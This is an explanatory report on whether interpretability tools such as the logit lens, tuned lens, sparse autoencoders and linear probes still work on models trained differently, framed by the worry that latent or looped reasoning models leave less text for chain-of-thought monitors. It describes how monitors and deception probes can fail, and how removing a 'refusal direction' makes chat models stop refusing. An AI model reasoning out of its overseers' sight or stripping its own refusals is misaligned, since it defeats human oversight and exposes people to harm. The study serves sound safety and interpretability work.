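# Does the Origin of a Model's Representations Decide Whether Interpretability Tools Transfer?

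## What are the tools, and what is the provenance of a representation?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. Most of its tools for language models come from work on transformers trained to predict the next word of a text. The transformer is the network design behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a network turns each word into a long list of numbers and changes the list layer by layer. The tools turn those numbers back into something a person can understand. Four widely used ones are the logit lens, the tuned lens, the sparse autoencoder and the linear probe. It is much less clear how well they work on networks whose internal numbers arose in some other way.

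Current reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this text, the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in such monitoring but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. A model that does more of its reasoning in vectors leaves less text to search. In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model on a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". A TechCrunch story excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms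 AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls the technique "recurrent depth". If models stop reasoning in words, tools that decode their internal states may be the only way left to monitor their reasoning.

### One sentence through a transformer

The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, makes a convenient example, because nostalgebraist's post *interpreting GPT* (2020) follows a sentence through it. The text begins "We train GPT-3, an aut". GPT-2 first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries, and looks up a vector of 1,600 numbers for each one. Then 48 layers process the vectors in turn. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

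hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + Fₖ(hₖ)

Here hₖ is the hidden state (also called an activation or a representation), the vector that the network holds for one token position at layer k. Fₖ is the layer's update, which also draws on the vectors at earlier positions, so the state above "aut" carries information about the words before it. Every layer adds to the same vector, and the running sum that passes up through the network is called the residual stream.

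The unembedding, a matrix W_U at the top of the model, converts the final 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores, one for each vocabulary entry. A last step turns the scores into probabilities. In this case, GPT-2 correctly predicts the next token, "oregressive", which completes the word "autoregressive".

### Four ways to decode a hidden state

The logit lens takes a hidden state from somewhere in the middle of the network and treats it as if it were the last one:

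LogitLens(h) = norm(h) W_U

The function norm rescales the vector, as the model does before its output. The method requires no fitting, because W_U is already part of the model. The result is a score for every word in the vocabulary. At the token "aut", some of GPT-2's earlier layers yield "oreceptor" (an autoreceptor is a part of a nerve cell), and later layers replace it with the right answer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as setting the updates of all the remaining layers to zero.

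It is a little surprising that the logit lens works. nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer, compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and produce nonsense under the lens. The post tentatively suggests that layers which add to a running sum have little reason to change coordinates, and that a standard training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither guarantees that the lens will work. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of two other text models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. Both models are ordinary next-word predictors, so if the lens fails on an exotic model, that alone is weak evidence that the model's origin caused the failure.

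The tuned lens adds a fitted correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

A is a square matrix and b a vector, which together make an affine map. To fit them, Belrose and colleagues run the model on ordinary text and minimise the average of

KL(model's final output ‖ tuned lens output)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The map compensates for representational drift, the tendency of a network to encode the same information differently at different depths. The fitting needs no human labels, and since the target is the model's own output, the lens has no incentive to pick up facts that the model lacks.

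That target is a drawback for anyone who wants to follow a chain of reasoning. If a model must work out 7 on the way to an answer of 21, the fitting procedure rewards a lens for showing 21 as early as possible, but not for showing 7. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

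A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does without the vocabulary. It rests on the assumption that a hidden state is roughly a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, each of which stands for one concept. The encoder picks the directions and their strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the state from them:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = D z

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector z has several times as many entries as h, and each column of the matrix D is one direction, called a feature. Researchers fit all of this on a large collection of hidden states by minimising

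‖h − D z‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second is the sum of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The autoencoder could lower the second term without making z any sparser by shrinking z and stretching D to match, so researchers hold each column of D at length one. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of z.

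An SAE outputs a list of active, unlabeled features. To find out what a feature represents, people or other language models examine the inputs that activate it most strongly. In principle, an SAE can therefore work on states that no unembedding could turn into words, although someone still has to make sense of the inputs.

With a linear probe, the researcher decides in advance what to look for. The starting point is a set of hidden states with labels, such as whether the sentence is positive or negative in tone, and the fitting finds a vector w and a number c such that

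ŷ = g(w·h + c)

predicts the label from the state. The function g turns the result into a probability. One trouble is that a probe may do well simply because it has enough freedom to fit anything. The usual check, which Barez and colleagues recommend reporting, is to fit a second probe to random labels and see how much worse it does.

Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. Later layers may not use it, and the same limit applies to the words a lens produces. Researchers test whether the model uses the information through interventions such as activation patching, in which they replace a hidden state with one from a different input and check whether the output changes accordingly.

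### The four parts of provenance

The provenance of a representation is how it came about. It has four parts: the weights training started from, the data, the objective (the quantity that training improves) and the architecture. People often say that a model does or does not "come from text" without distinguishing these parts, and the models in dispute differ in which parts were changed.

The mildest case is a chat model such as Vicuna, which is an existing text model, LLaMA, trained a little further. A reasoning model that learns to reproduce a larger model's step-by-step solutions is a similar case. Researchers call this distillation, which is confusing because the word also refers to something quite different.

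The other kind of distillation compresses written reasoning into vectors. *CODI* (Shen, Yan et al., 2025) trains a single network as both teacher and student. The teacher learns to write out its reasoning before the answer, while the student first produces six continuous thoughts, which are vectors fed back into the network in place of written tokens. An extra loss term pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's in every layer, but only at the token just before the answer. When a small model is trained to imitate a larger one's solutions, it receives only text, and the training doesn't specify how to encode it. CODI instead trains the student to match part of the teacher's internal state, though the continuous thoughts have no target of their own.

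Coconut is the older method for continuous thoughts. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, take the last hidden state, which the unembedding would normally convert into a word, and feed it back as the next input. They first train the model on full written reasoning, then replace the written steps with continuous thoughts stage by stage, starting from the first step. The loss covers only the remaining text, so a thought has to help predict the later steps but does not have to encode the step it replaced. Both methods began on small models, though *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has since reproduced them on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

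Looped models change the architecture more deeply, by applying the same block of layers several times for each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) introduces Huginn, which has two entry layers, a block of four layers that repeats, and two exit layers. The number of repeats varied randomly during training and averaged about 32. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) introduces Ouro, which sends each token through its entire stack of 24 or 48 layers four times.

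Huginn's and Ouro's representations derive from text, even though their developers trained both models from scratch. Huginn learned to predict the next word on about 800 billion tokens of web text, scientific writing and code. Ouro learned the same task on 7.7 trillion tokens, which included written chains of thought in the last stage of pretraining. GPT-2 also started from random weights, so the two models differ from it mainly in having a loop.

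The last group is models that learn from reward. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, such as correct answers to mathematics problems, and it does not require text to imitate. Reasoning models are usually trained this way after pretraining on text, and they still write their reasoning in words. (Zhu and colleagues tried reward training on Ouro but got no significant improvement over the fine-tuned version, so Ouro is not an example.) A network that learns a game from reward alone, with no text in its training, is much less closely related to models pretrained on text.

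| Model | Starting weights | Data | Objective | Architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | LLaMA | conversations | next word | unchanged |
| Student of a larger model's written solutions | pretrained text model | the written solutions | next word | unchanged |
| Coconut | GPT-2 | problems with written steps | next word, on the remaining text only | last hidden state returns as input |
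| CODI | GPT-2 or Llama 3.2 1B | problems with written steps | next word, plus a match between hidden states at one token | as Coconut, with a small added network |
| Huginn | random | text and code | next word, after the last loop | four-layer block in a loop |
| Ouro | random | text and code | next word, after every loop | whole stack in a loop |
| Reasoning model trained by reward | pretrained text model | problems with checkable answers | reward | unchanged |
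| Game-playing network | random | play | reward | varies |

Text enters every row but the last, through the data or the starting weights. The columns also tend to change together, so if a tool works on CODI and fails on Huginn, the cause could be the starting weights, the loop, or the loss, and we cannot tell which from that comparison. The objective column also does not show a distinction that may matter more than origin. Ouro's training required the state at the end of every loop to yield a next word through the unembedding, whereas Coconut's did not require this of a continuous thought.

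### Frozen and refitted tools

People who report that a tool "transfers" may be referring to a frozen tool, which was fitted on one model and applied unchanged to another, or a refitted tool, which uses the same method but is fitted again on the new model. Belrose and colleagues tried both with Vicuna: they copied over the affine maps they had fitted on LLaMA, and they also fitted new ones. Even the copied lens used Vicuna's own unembedding. The distinction doesn't apply to the logit lens, which has nothing to fit.

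A frozen tool can fail completely on a model where a refitted one works. Suppose a second model behaves exactly like the first, but at some middle layer it stores each hidden state h as Rh, where R is a rotation matrix. A frozen probe now computes w·(Rh), which in general is unrelated to the label. Rotations preserve dot products, so (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, and a refitted probe can recover its full accuracy by learning Rw. A refitted tuned lens can undo the rotation with its matrix A, and a refitted SAE can learn the dictionary RD. The logit lens fails because it has nothing to refit.

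A frozen tool may thus fail only because the coordinates have changed. If a refitted tool fails despite having enough data, the failure needs a further explanation. But success with a refitted tool is less useful than success with a frozen one, because refitting requires access to the new model's hidden states and, for a probe, new labels. A deception probe, for example, requires examples in which the new model is known to be deceiving, and these may be hard to find if the model does not reason in words.

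### The conjecture about alien representations

CODI's network learns to reason in words and in vectors at the same time, with the same weights. Some interpretability researchers conjecture that this keeps its vectors readable, because a network trained to do both may well do them in similar ways. They add that pure reinforcement learning, without a verbal teacher, may produce more alien representations, on which techniques like the logit lens would work less well.

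"Alien" could describe a state that encodes familiar content in unfamiliar coordinates, as in the rotation example, or one that encodes something people have no word for. Barez and colleagues allow for the second possibility, since they define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. Refitting solves the problem in the first case but would help much less in the second. A tuned lens can only return entries from the vocabulary. An SAE might isolate the feature, but the researcher might have no idea what to call it, and nobody could write the labels for a probe.

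The conjecture also combines removing the verbal teacher with switching from predicting words to earning reward, but these changes need not happen together. Coconut's later stages drop the written version of the replaced steps but still train on words, while most reward-trained reasoning models start from weights already shaped by text. It is not obvious how alien to expect the hidden states to be in either case.

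## What must stay the same for a tool to keep working?

A frozen tool can fail just because a new model uses different coordinates. Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It rewards a network only for its outputs, and many sets of hidden states produce the same outputs.

### Rotating a network without changing its behaviour

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate every hidden state of a transformer and adjust the weights so that the outputs stay exactly the same. Write a hidden state as a row of numbers h, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), so that QQᵀ = I. The construction goes through the network from bottom to top:

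1. Multiply the table of token vectors by Q. Every state now starts out as hQ instead of h.
2. The normalisation divides a vector by its length. Q doesn't change lengths, so norm(hQ) = norm(h)Q.
3. Replace the first matrix of each block, M₁, with QᵀM₁. Since norm(h)QQᵀM₁ = norm(h)M₁, the nonlinear part of the block receives the same numbers as before.
4. Replace the last matrix of each block, M₂, with M₂Q. The block's update becomes F(h)Q, and the running sum becomes hQ + F(h)Q = (h + F(h))Q.
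5. Replace the unembedding W_U with QᵀW_U. The two rotations cancel, and every word gets its old score.

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out one direction. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices. This lets them compress models by rotating the states so that some coordinates hardly matter, then deleting those coordinates.

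The logit lens still works after this rotation because at any layer it computes norm(hQ)QᵀW_U, which equals norm(h)W_U. It failed in the earlier example because only a middle layer had been rotated, not the unembedding.

A frozen probe fails as it did in that example. A frozen SAE fails at both steps, because its encoder also takes dot products with fixed directions and its decoder rebuilds the state in the old coordinates. A frozen tuned lens computes norm(hQA + b)QᵀW_U. It gives the old result for every state only if QA = AQ and bQ = b, leaving aside an overall change of scale. The map with A = I and b = 0 meets these conditions, but it is just the logit lens. A map that actually corrects the state usually won't meet them, and refitting fixes this by finding QᵀAQ and bQ. The maps that Belrose and colleagues copied from LLaMA did work on Vicuna, so that fine-tuning probably rotated the states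 little.

| Tool | Works frozen if | Works refitted if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | the layer shares the coordinates in which the unembedding reads the final state | nothing to refit |
| Tuned lens | the layer's coordinates and their relation to the final layer's are unchanged | an affine map can carry the state into the final layer's coordinates |
| SAE | the same directions still stand for the same features, at similar strengths | the state is still roughly a sum of a few directions |
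| Linear probe | the two classes still fall on the same sides of the old threshold along w | some direction still separates the classes |

### A probe in two dimensions

A rotation can also make a frozen probe less accurate without making it useless. Suppose that hidden states have two entries and that the two classes are equally common. Positive examples centre on (1, 0), negative ones centre on (−1, 0), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The probe is w = (1, 0) with its threshold at zero.

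An example is misclassified if noise moves it more than two standard deviations towards the other class. Accuracy is therefore Φ(2), or about 97.7%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AUROC, the other common measure, is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The difference between these scores has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5√2, so AUROC is Φ(2.83), or about 0.998.

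| Change to the hidden states | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| rotation by 60° | 84.1% | 0.92 |
| shift of +1 along the probe | about 75% | 0.998 |

The rotation moves the class centres to ±0.5 along the old probe's direction, because cos 60° = 0.5, but leaves the noise unchanged. Refitting the probe to w = (0.5, 0.87) restores accuracy to 97.7%.

The shift moves the centres to 2 and 0. Every positive example still outranks the same negative ones, so AUROC doesn't change, but half of the negatives now lie above the threshold. A deception monitor with this fault would raise a false alarm on half of all honest answers, and reporting only AUROC would hide the problem. Moving the threshold to 1 fixes it and takes much less work than refitting. Finding that threshold doesn't require labels, because 1 is the average of all the scores.

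Unrelated directions look more alike in two dimensions than they do in a real model. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 (1/√2048) with the probe, and if used as a probe it would be right about 52% of the time. A cosine of 0.5 between an old probe and a new one is therefore a strong resemblance, more than twenty times the typical chance value. How well the old probe works depends on the noise, which in real models is much larger in some directions than in others.

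### Measuring how well an SAE fits

An SAE has no labels to get right, so researchers judge it by its reconstruction ĥ. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is the average over many states and h̄ is the mean state. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. Explained variance is 1 − FVU, so it turns negative when the SAE does worse than that guess. The other measure is the rise in the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next word, when ĥ replaces h and the remaining layers run as usual:

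ΔL = L(ĥ) − L(h)

*Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, treats ΔL as the main measure and FVU as secondary. The two can disagree because FVU gives the most weight to directions in which the states vary most, and ΔL to directions that later layers use. SAEs for the residual stream had roughly the same FVU as SAEs for the outputs of single layers, but they raised the loss more. The paper's explanation is that everything downstream depends on the residual stream, while one layer's output is only a small part of it. Conversely, when SAEs fitted on a base model were applied to its chat version, the loss rose little but the FVU looked worse, perhaps because chat training had added features that hardly affect the next word.

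FVU can also look excellent for a bad reason. Many models produce massive activations, a few enormous values that put most of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds a share s of the variance, then

FVU = s · FVU(that direction) + (1 − s) · FVU(everything else)

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that on Qwen-2.5-7B, where s is about 0.999, SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. Removing the dominant direction before fitting and adding it back afterwards reduced the damage to the model by up to 44%. This matters when comparing models of different origins, because two equally good SAEs will get different FVUs if the models differ in s.

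Some papers rescale the loss instead. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports "loss recovered", which is 1 − ΔL/ΔL₀, where ΔL₀ is the rise in loss when zeros replace the state. This rise can be very large, which can easily make an SAE look better than it is. If zeros raise the loss by 10 and the SAE raises it by 0.3, the SAE recovers 97%. *SAEBench* (2025) treats a good balance of sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient, because small improvements in that balance may not make an SAE more useful for interpretability.

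In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether rotations like Q occur in practice, using nine small models from Pythia, a family of open text models. The nine differ only in their random seed. McCann fitted an SAE on one model and applied it unchanged to the others, and from the third layer up the average explained variance was negative. After McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of models at each layer, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

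Most of the frozen SAE's failure thus came from a difference in coordinates, even though the models had the same data, objective and architecture. The SAE also failed within a single training run. Explained variance fell from 0.91 to −0.86 between steps 3,000 and 143,000, and a rotation raised it only to 0.73.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove the SAE found the same features. After the rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activity on the old model and on the new one was only 0.25 to 0.44. In a much smaller model McCann also studied, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real hidden states had reconstruction scores between 0.94 and 0.98.

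### Drift between layers

Coordinates also change from layer to layer within a single model. Belrose and colleagues measured this in two ways on Pythia 12B. They measured covariance similarity by taking the cosine between two layers' covariance matrices, which record how strongly each pair of hidden-state entries varies together. They measured the transfer penalty by applying one layer's tuned lens to another layer and recording how much the lens's prediction error rose.

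The penalties were small between neighbouring layers. Across pairs of layers, the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between covariance similarity and penalty was −0.78, so a lens tended to transfer worse when the covariances differed more. Part of this correlation may reflect distance, since both tend to change as layers get further apart. Covariance also misses some changes, such as a shift of every state by the same vector, and the probe example showed how much harm a shift can do.

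Belrose and colleagues saw a smooth drift only after removing a few outlier dimensions, two of which appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the covariance. Lenses transferred worse from layers with these outliers to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

The logit lens does not correct for any of this, which helps explain why it fails on some ordinary text models, including BLOOM, OPT-125M and GPT-Neo. On a sample passage, the lens gave nothing interpretable for the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo before layer 21. It was also biased towards certain words. At most layers, its average word distribution differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. The distributions of the smallest and largest Pythia models that Belrose and colleagues compared differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens removed most of the bias.

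All of these models learned from text, but next-word training applies the unembedding only after the last layer. The objective does not require a state at layer 10 to make sense when decoded the same way. The logit lens needs a repair, which shows that training on text is not enough to make a state readable.

Refitting has limits too. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B on five kinds of prompt, including sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". The logit lens never gave the right answer in layers 0 to 15, and tuned lenses found answers only two to five layers earlier than the logit lens. A small nonlinear network placed before the unembedding found the next item of a sequence more than 90% of the time by layer 5. This suggests that the early layers hold the answer in a form no affine map can extract. However, Billa fitted the nonlinear network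 to correct answers, so the network may have learned to do part of the task itself.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that linear tools work on transformers because the unembedding is linear, so any feature it uses must lie along fixed directions. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear output network in place of the unembedding. The model got about 95% right, while a linear probe fitted to the same hidden states got about 20%. Guessing would get about 1%. In some runs the model still arranged the numbers in a circle and the probe succeeded, so a nonlinear output network allows hidden states that a linear probe can't read, but doesn't always produce them.

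### Readable does not mean used

A probe can also decode information that the model does not use. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia models through training. By step 1,000, probes could decode the target variable almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The largest model's own answers began near chance, at 0.52, and reached 0.91 only at the last checkpoint. Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state to test whether the answer would change. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this had no more effect than adding a random direction. In four of the other five, it moved the answer the wrong way. The one remaining success is about what chance would produce in 48 tests.

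The models may still have used the variable, because the direction that best separates two classes need not be the one that later layers use. Activation patching avoids this problem by inserting a whole hidden state that the model produced. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves a hidden state, and inserts it at the same place in the Colosseum run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", later layers use the state's information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so a difference in language or question type can't explain the change.

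*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports both kinds of test on one syntax problem. Pushing along the probe's direction had no effect at any strength, but patching changed the model's behaviour at particular layers. Someone who had only tried pushing would have wrongly concluded that the state didn't affect behaviour.

A probe may also mix directions that the model uses with others that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to break a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing these shared features flipped the answer between true and false on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.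 The gap was narrower, at 12% against 8.5%, on statements that weren't used to choose the features.

A state can also influence a model's answer even when probes decode little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such states in the middle layers of image models that count objects, where probes could barely decode the count. The tuned lens matched its model more closely. When Belrose and colleagues erased directions one at a time from the states of Pythia 410M, the directions with the largest effect on the lens's output also tended to have the largest effect on the model's (ρ = 0.89).

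Patching can mislead too. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two versions of it. Inserting a state from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. If two parts of a network can each supply the answer, corrupting one of them leaves the answer unchanged, so a part that matters looks useless. But patching needs no fitted directions or vocabulary, and the inserted state is already in the model's own coordinates, so a rotation doesn't affect the result. Patching can therefore be used on a model of any origin, as long as someone can find two inputs that differ in the right way.

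## Do tools fitted to a base model survive further training on text?

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model's weights, so at the first step the new model has exactly the old coordinates and every frozen tool works. Whether the tools keep working depends on how far later steps move the hidden states. Developers usually release several successors to each base model, so this also affects how often someone has to refit the tools. Refitting SAEs takes a lot of computing power. Fitting the *Gemma Scope* collection took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

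### A tuned lens moved from LLaMA to Vicuna

Belrose and colleagues tested their copied and refitted lenses on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model. Both lenses were trained on RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training text. On fresh RedPajama text, the copied lens's KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the refitted lens's. On a set of conversations with an AI assistant, they found no significant difference between the two. The copied lens also did much better than the logit lens.

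An English token is about four bytes long, so the worst-case gap of 0.3 bits per byte is a little over one bit per token, which is not trivial. The gap appeared on web text and not on conversations, even though Vicuna's extra training consisted of conversations, probably because both lenses were fitted only on web text. The refitted lens had been fitted to Vicuna's processing of web pages, which helped it on that kind of text, but neither lens had been fitted on chat. A lens fitted on Vicuna's conversations might still have beaten both.

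### SAEs on chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, ran the same kind of comparison with SAEs. They took three base models and their chat versions: Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the first generation of Gemma 2B. For each pair they fitted one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, at the same middle layer and on the same collection of text. They then swapped the SAEs. On Mistral-7B this gave the following results:

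| SAE fitted on | Applied to | Rise in loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance | Active features per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| base | base | 0.12 | 98.7% | 68.1% | 95 |
| chat | chat | 0.08 | 99.0% | 69.2% | 101 |
| base | chat | 0.10 | 98.9% | 60.9% | 126 |
| chat | base | 0.28 | 96.8% | 52.6% | 72 |

On the chat model, the frozen base SAE does almost as well as the SAE fitted to that model when measured by loss, but clearly worse when measured by explained variance. It also needs about a quarter more features to reach that performance.

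The chat SAE worked less well on the base model than the base SAE did on the chat model. If chat training had mainly added new features, one would expect the opposite, because the base SAE would lack them. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the base SAE used 126 features on the chat model while the chat SAE used only 72 on the base model, and more active features make reconstruction easier.

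These figures come from ordinary text, not chat. Kissane and colleagues also tested both SAEs on about 50 responses written by Mistral's chat version. The base SAE raised the loss from 0.16 to 0.49, and the chat SAE raised it to 0.46. The base SAE was again nearly as good as the chat SAE, but neither was good, since both roughly tripled the loss. Loss recovered was still above 97% for both.

*Gemma Scope* reports the same gap between loss and variance on 1,024 responses generated by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The paper's tentative explanation is that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features more or less active, and adds a few chat features that hardly affect the next word. Changing how active the existing features are does little harm to a frozen SAE, because its directions still represent the same things.

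A feature can matter a great deal for safety even if it has little influence on the average next word. Refusal is a good test, because base models rarely refuse anything. Researchers find a chat model's "refusal direction" by subtracting its average hidden state on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. If they remove this direction from the hidden states, the model mostly stops refusing. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, checked how well SAEs preserve this direction in Gemma 2 2B by comparing the frozen Gemma Scope SAEs with copies they had trained further on chat data.

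The frozen SAE rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, and the chat-trained copy reached 0.98. Squaring these values gives the share of each rebuilt direction that lies along the original, which is 74% for the frozen SAE and 96% for the copy.

The frozen SAEs also raised the loss on the chat model's own responses more than the chat-trained copies did. Without an SAE, the loss was 0.30. Across five layers, the frozen SAEs added between 0.13 and 0.18, four to seven times as much as the copies, which added between 0.02 and 0.04. The gap looks smaller when measured by loss recovered, which was 98 or 99% for the frozen SAEs and 100% for the copies. Yeo and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for their work because they look for features in the user's prompt, where the two kinds of SAE did about equally well. It probably matters more to someone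 who wants to monitor what a chat model writes.

Reconstruction doesn't show that the frozen features still affect the chat model's behavior. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, provide some evidence that they do. They applied a frozen Gemma Scope SAE to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and picked out features that were active on hazardous biology. Setting each of these features to a large negative value whenever it was active made the model get many biology questions wrong.

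This could have happened because adding any large vector disrupts the model. To check, Farrell and colleagues kept the same triggers but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. The model forgot much less biology, and its general loss rose more, so the frozen directions did have a specific effect on the chat model. On the first-generation Gemma 2B, however, random directions worked just as well as the chosen ones, even though the team had fitted that SAE on the chat model. Refitting an SAE therefore does not guarantee that its directions have a specific effect.

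### The same features on different inputs

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested frozen SAEs on the newer models Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, in two sizes each and at three depths. They fitted each SAE to a base model using two billion tokens of general text. To change one thing at a time, they first ran the base model on conversations, then ran the chat model on the same conversations.

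Switching to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and using the chat model then added another 2 to 3%. Most of the deterioration therefore came from the change in text and would have occurred without any fine-tuning. A study that fits a tool on web pages and tests it on a chat model's conversations would be wrong to blame the whole loss on fine-tuning. The SAEs lost hardly anything on Qwen2.5, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations already in the training data of Qwen's base models.

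One explanation for such results is that the two models' hidden states are nearly identical. To test this, the team ran both versions on the same text and kept only the tokens where the two states had a cosine below 0.9. These were between 13 and 17% of tokens, depending on the depth. For each one they computed

ER = ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² / ‖h_chat − h_base‖²

where ĥ_chat is the frozen SAE's reconstruction of the chat model's state. A value below 1 means that the reconstruction lies closer to the chat model's state than the base model's state does, so the SAE has captured some of what changed. The values were between 0.3 and 0.7. It isn't a very hard test, because selecting tokens with a large difference makes the denominator large.

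Galichin and colleagues then compared which features were active in the two models. The number of shared features, divided by the number active in either model, was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE activates exactly 100 features per token, so only about 18 to 67 of the 100 were the same. They call this feature drift. The SAE still fits the model's activations, but its features activate on different tokens.

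Feature drift is easy to miss and could mislead someone who uses a frozen SAE. A label based on the inputs that activate a feature in the base model may be wrong for the chat model, even if the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations well.

Refusal in Gemma 2 2B shows how much this can matter. Galichin and colleagues looked for features of the frozen base SAE that were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. They did this once with the base model's states and once with the chat model's, and took the top 64 features each time. Only five features appeared on both lists. Combined as well as possible, the 64 features from the chat model gave a direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the refusal direction, and those from the base model gave 0.34. (Yeo and colleagues got 0.86 because they used the whole SAE, not just 64 features.)

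The difference was larger when the team intervened on the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Removing the direction built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. When added to harmless requests, the direction from the chat model's list made the chat model refuse about half of the time, compared with less than 5% for the direction from the base model's list.

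So the base SAE already contained the directions needed to control refusal in the chat model, but identifying them required running the chat model.

### Pruned models

Compression changes a model without training it on anything new. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B by setting half of the weights in their layers to zero. Their method ranks each weight by

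|Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the typical size of the input it multiplies. It then deletes the lowest-ranked half, with no retraining.

In the residual stream of Gemma's layer 12, the frozen SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model, and an SAE fitted on the pruned model explained 88.3%. Yet the frozen SAE raised the model's loss less, from 3.13 to 3.23, while the refitted one raised it to 3.30. The gap in explained variance was larger for the attention outputs, where the frozen SAE explained 80.2% and the refitted one 85.9%.

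Another test used the SAEs to change one fact, such as a city's country, and checked whether other facts stayed the same. Neither SAE was consistently better. The frozen SAE scored 0.58 to the other's 0.64 on the country of a city, but 0.79 to the other's 0.63 on the birth country of a Nobel laureate.

It makes sense that pruning does little harm to a frozen SAE, because the network cannot learn new coordinates without retraining. Gupte and colleagues did not test quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

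### Where frozen SAEs fail

In one of Kissane and colleagues' three model pairs, the SAE from the first-generation Gemma 2B failed completely on the chat version. The team thinks this happened because the two models' weights differ by an unusually large amount. Frozen SAEs do work on Gemma 2, so the problem seems to come from how Google trained that particular chat model, not from the Gemma family.

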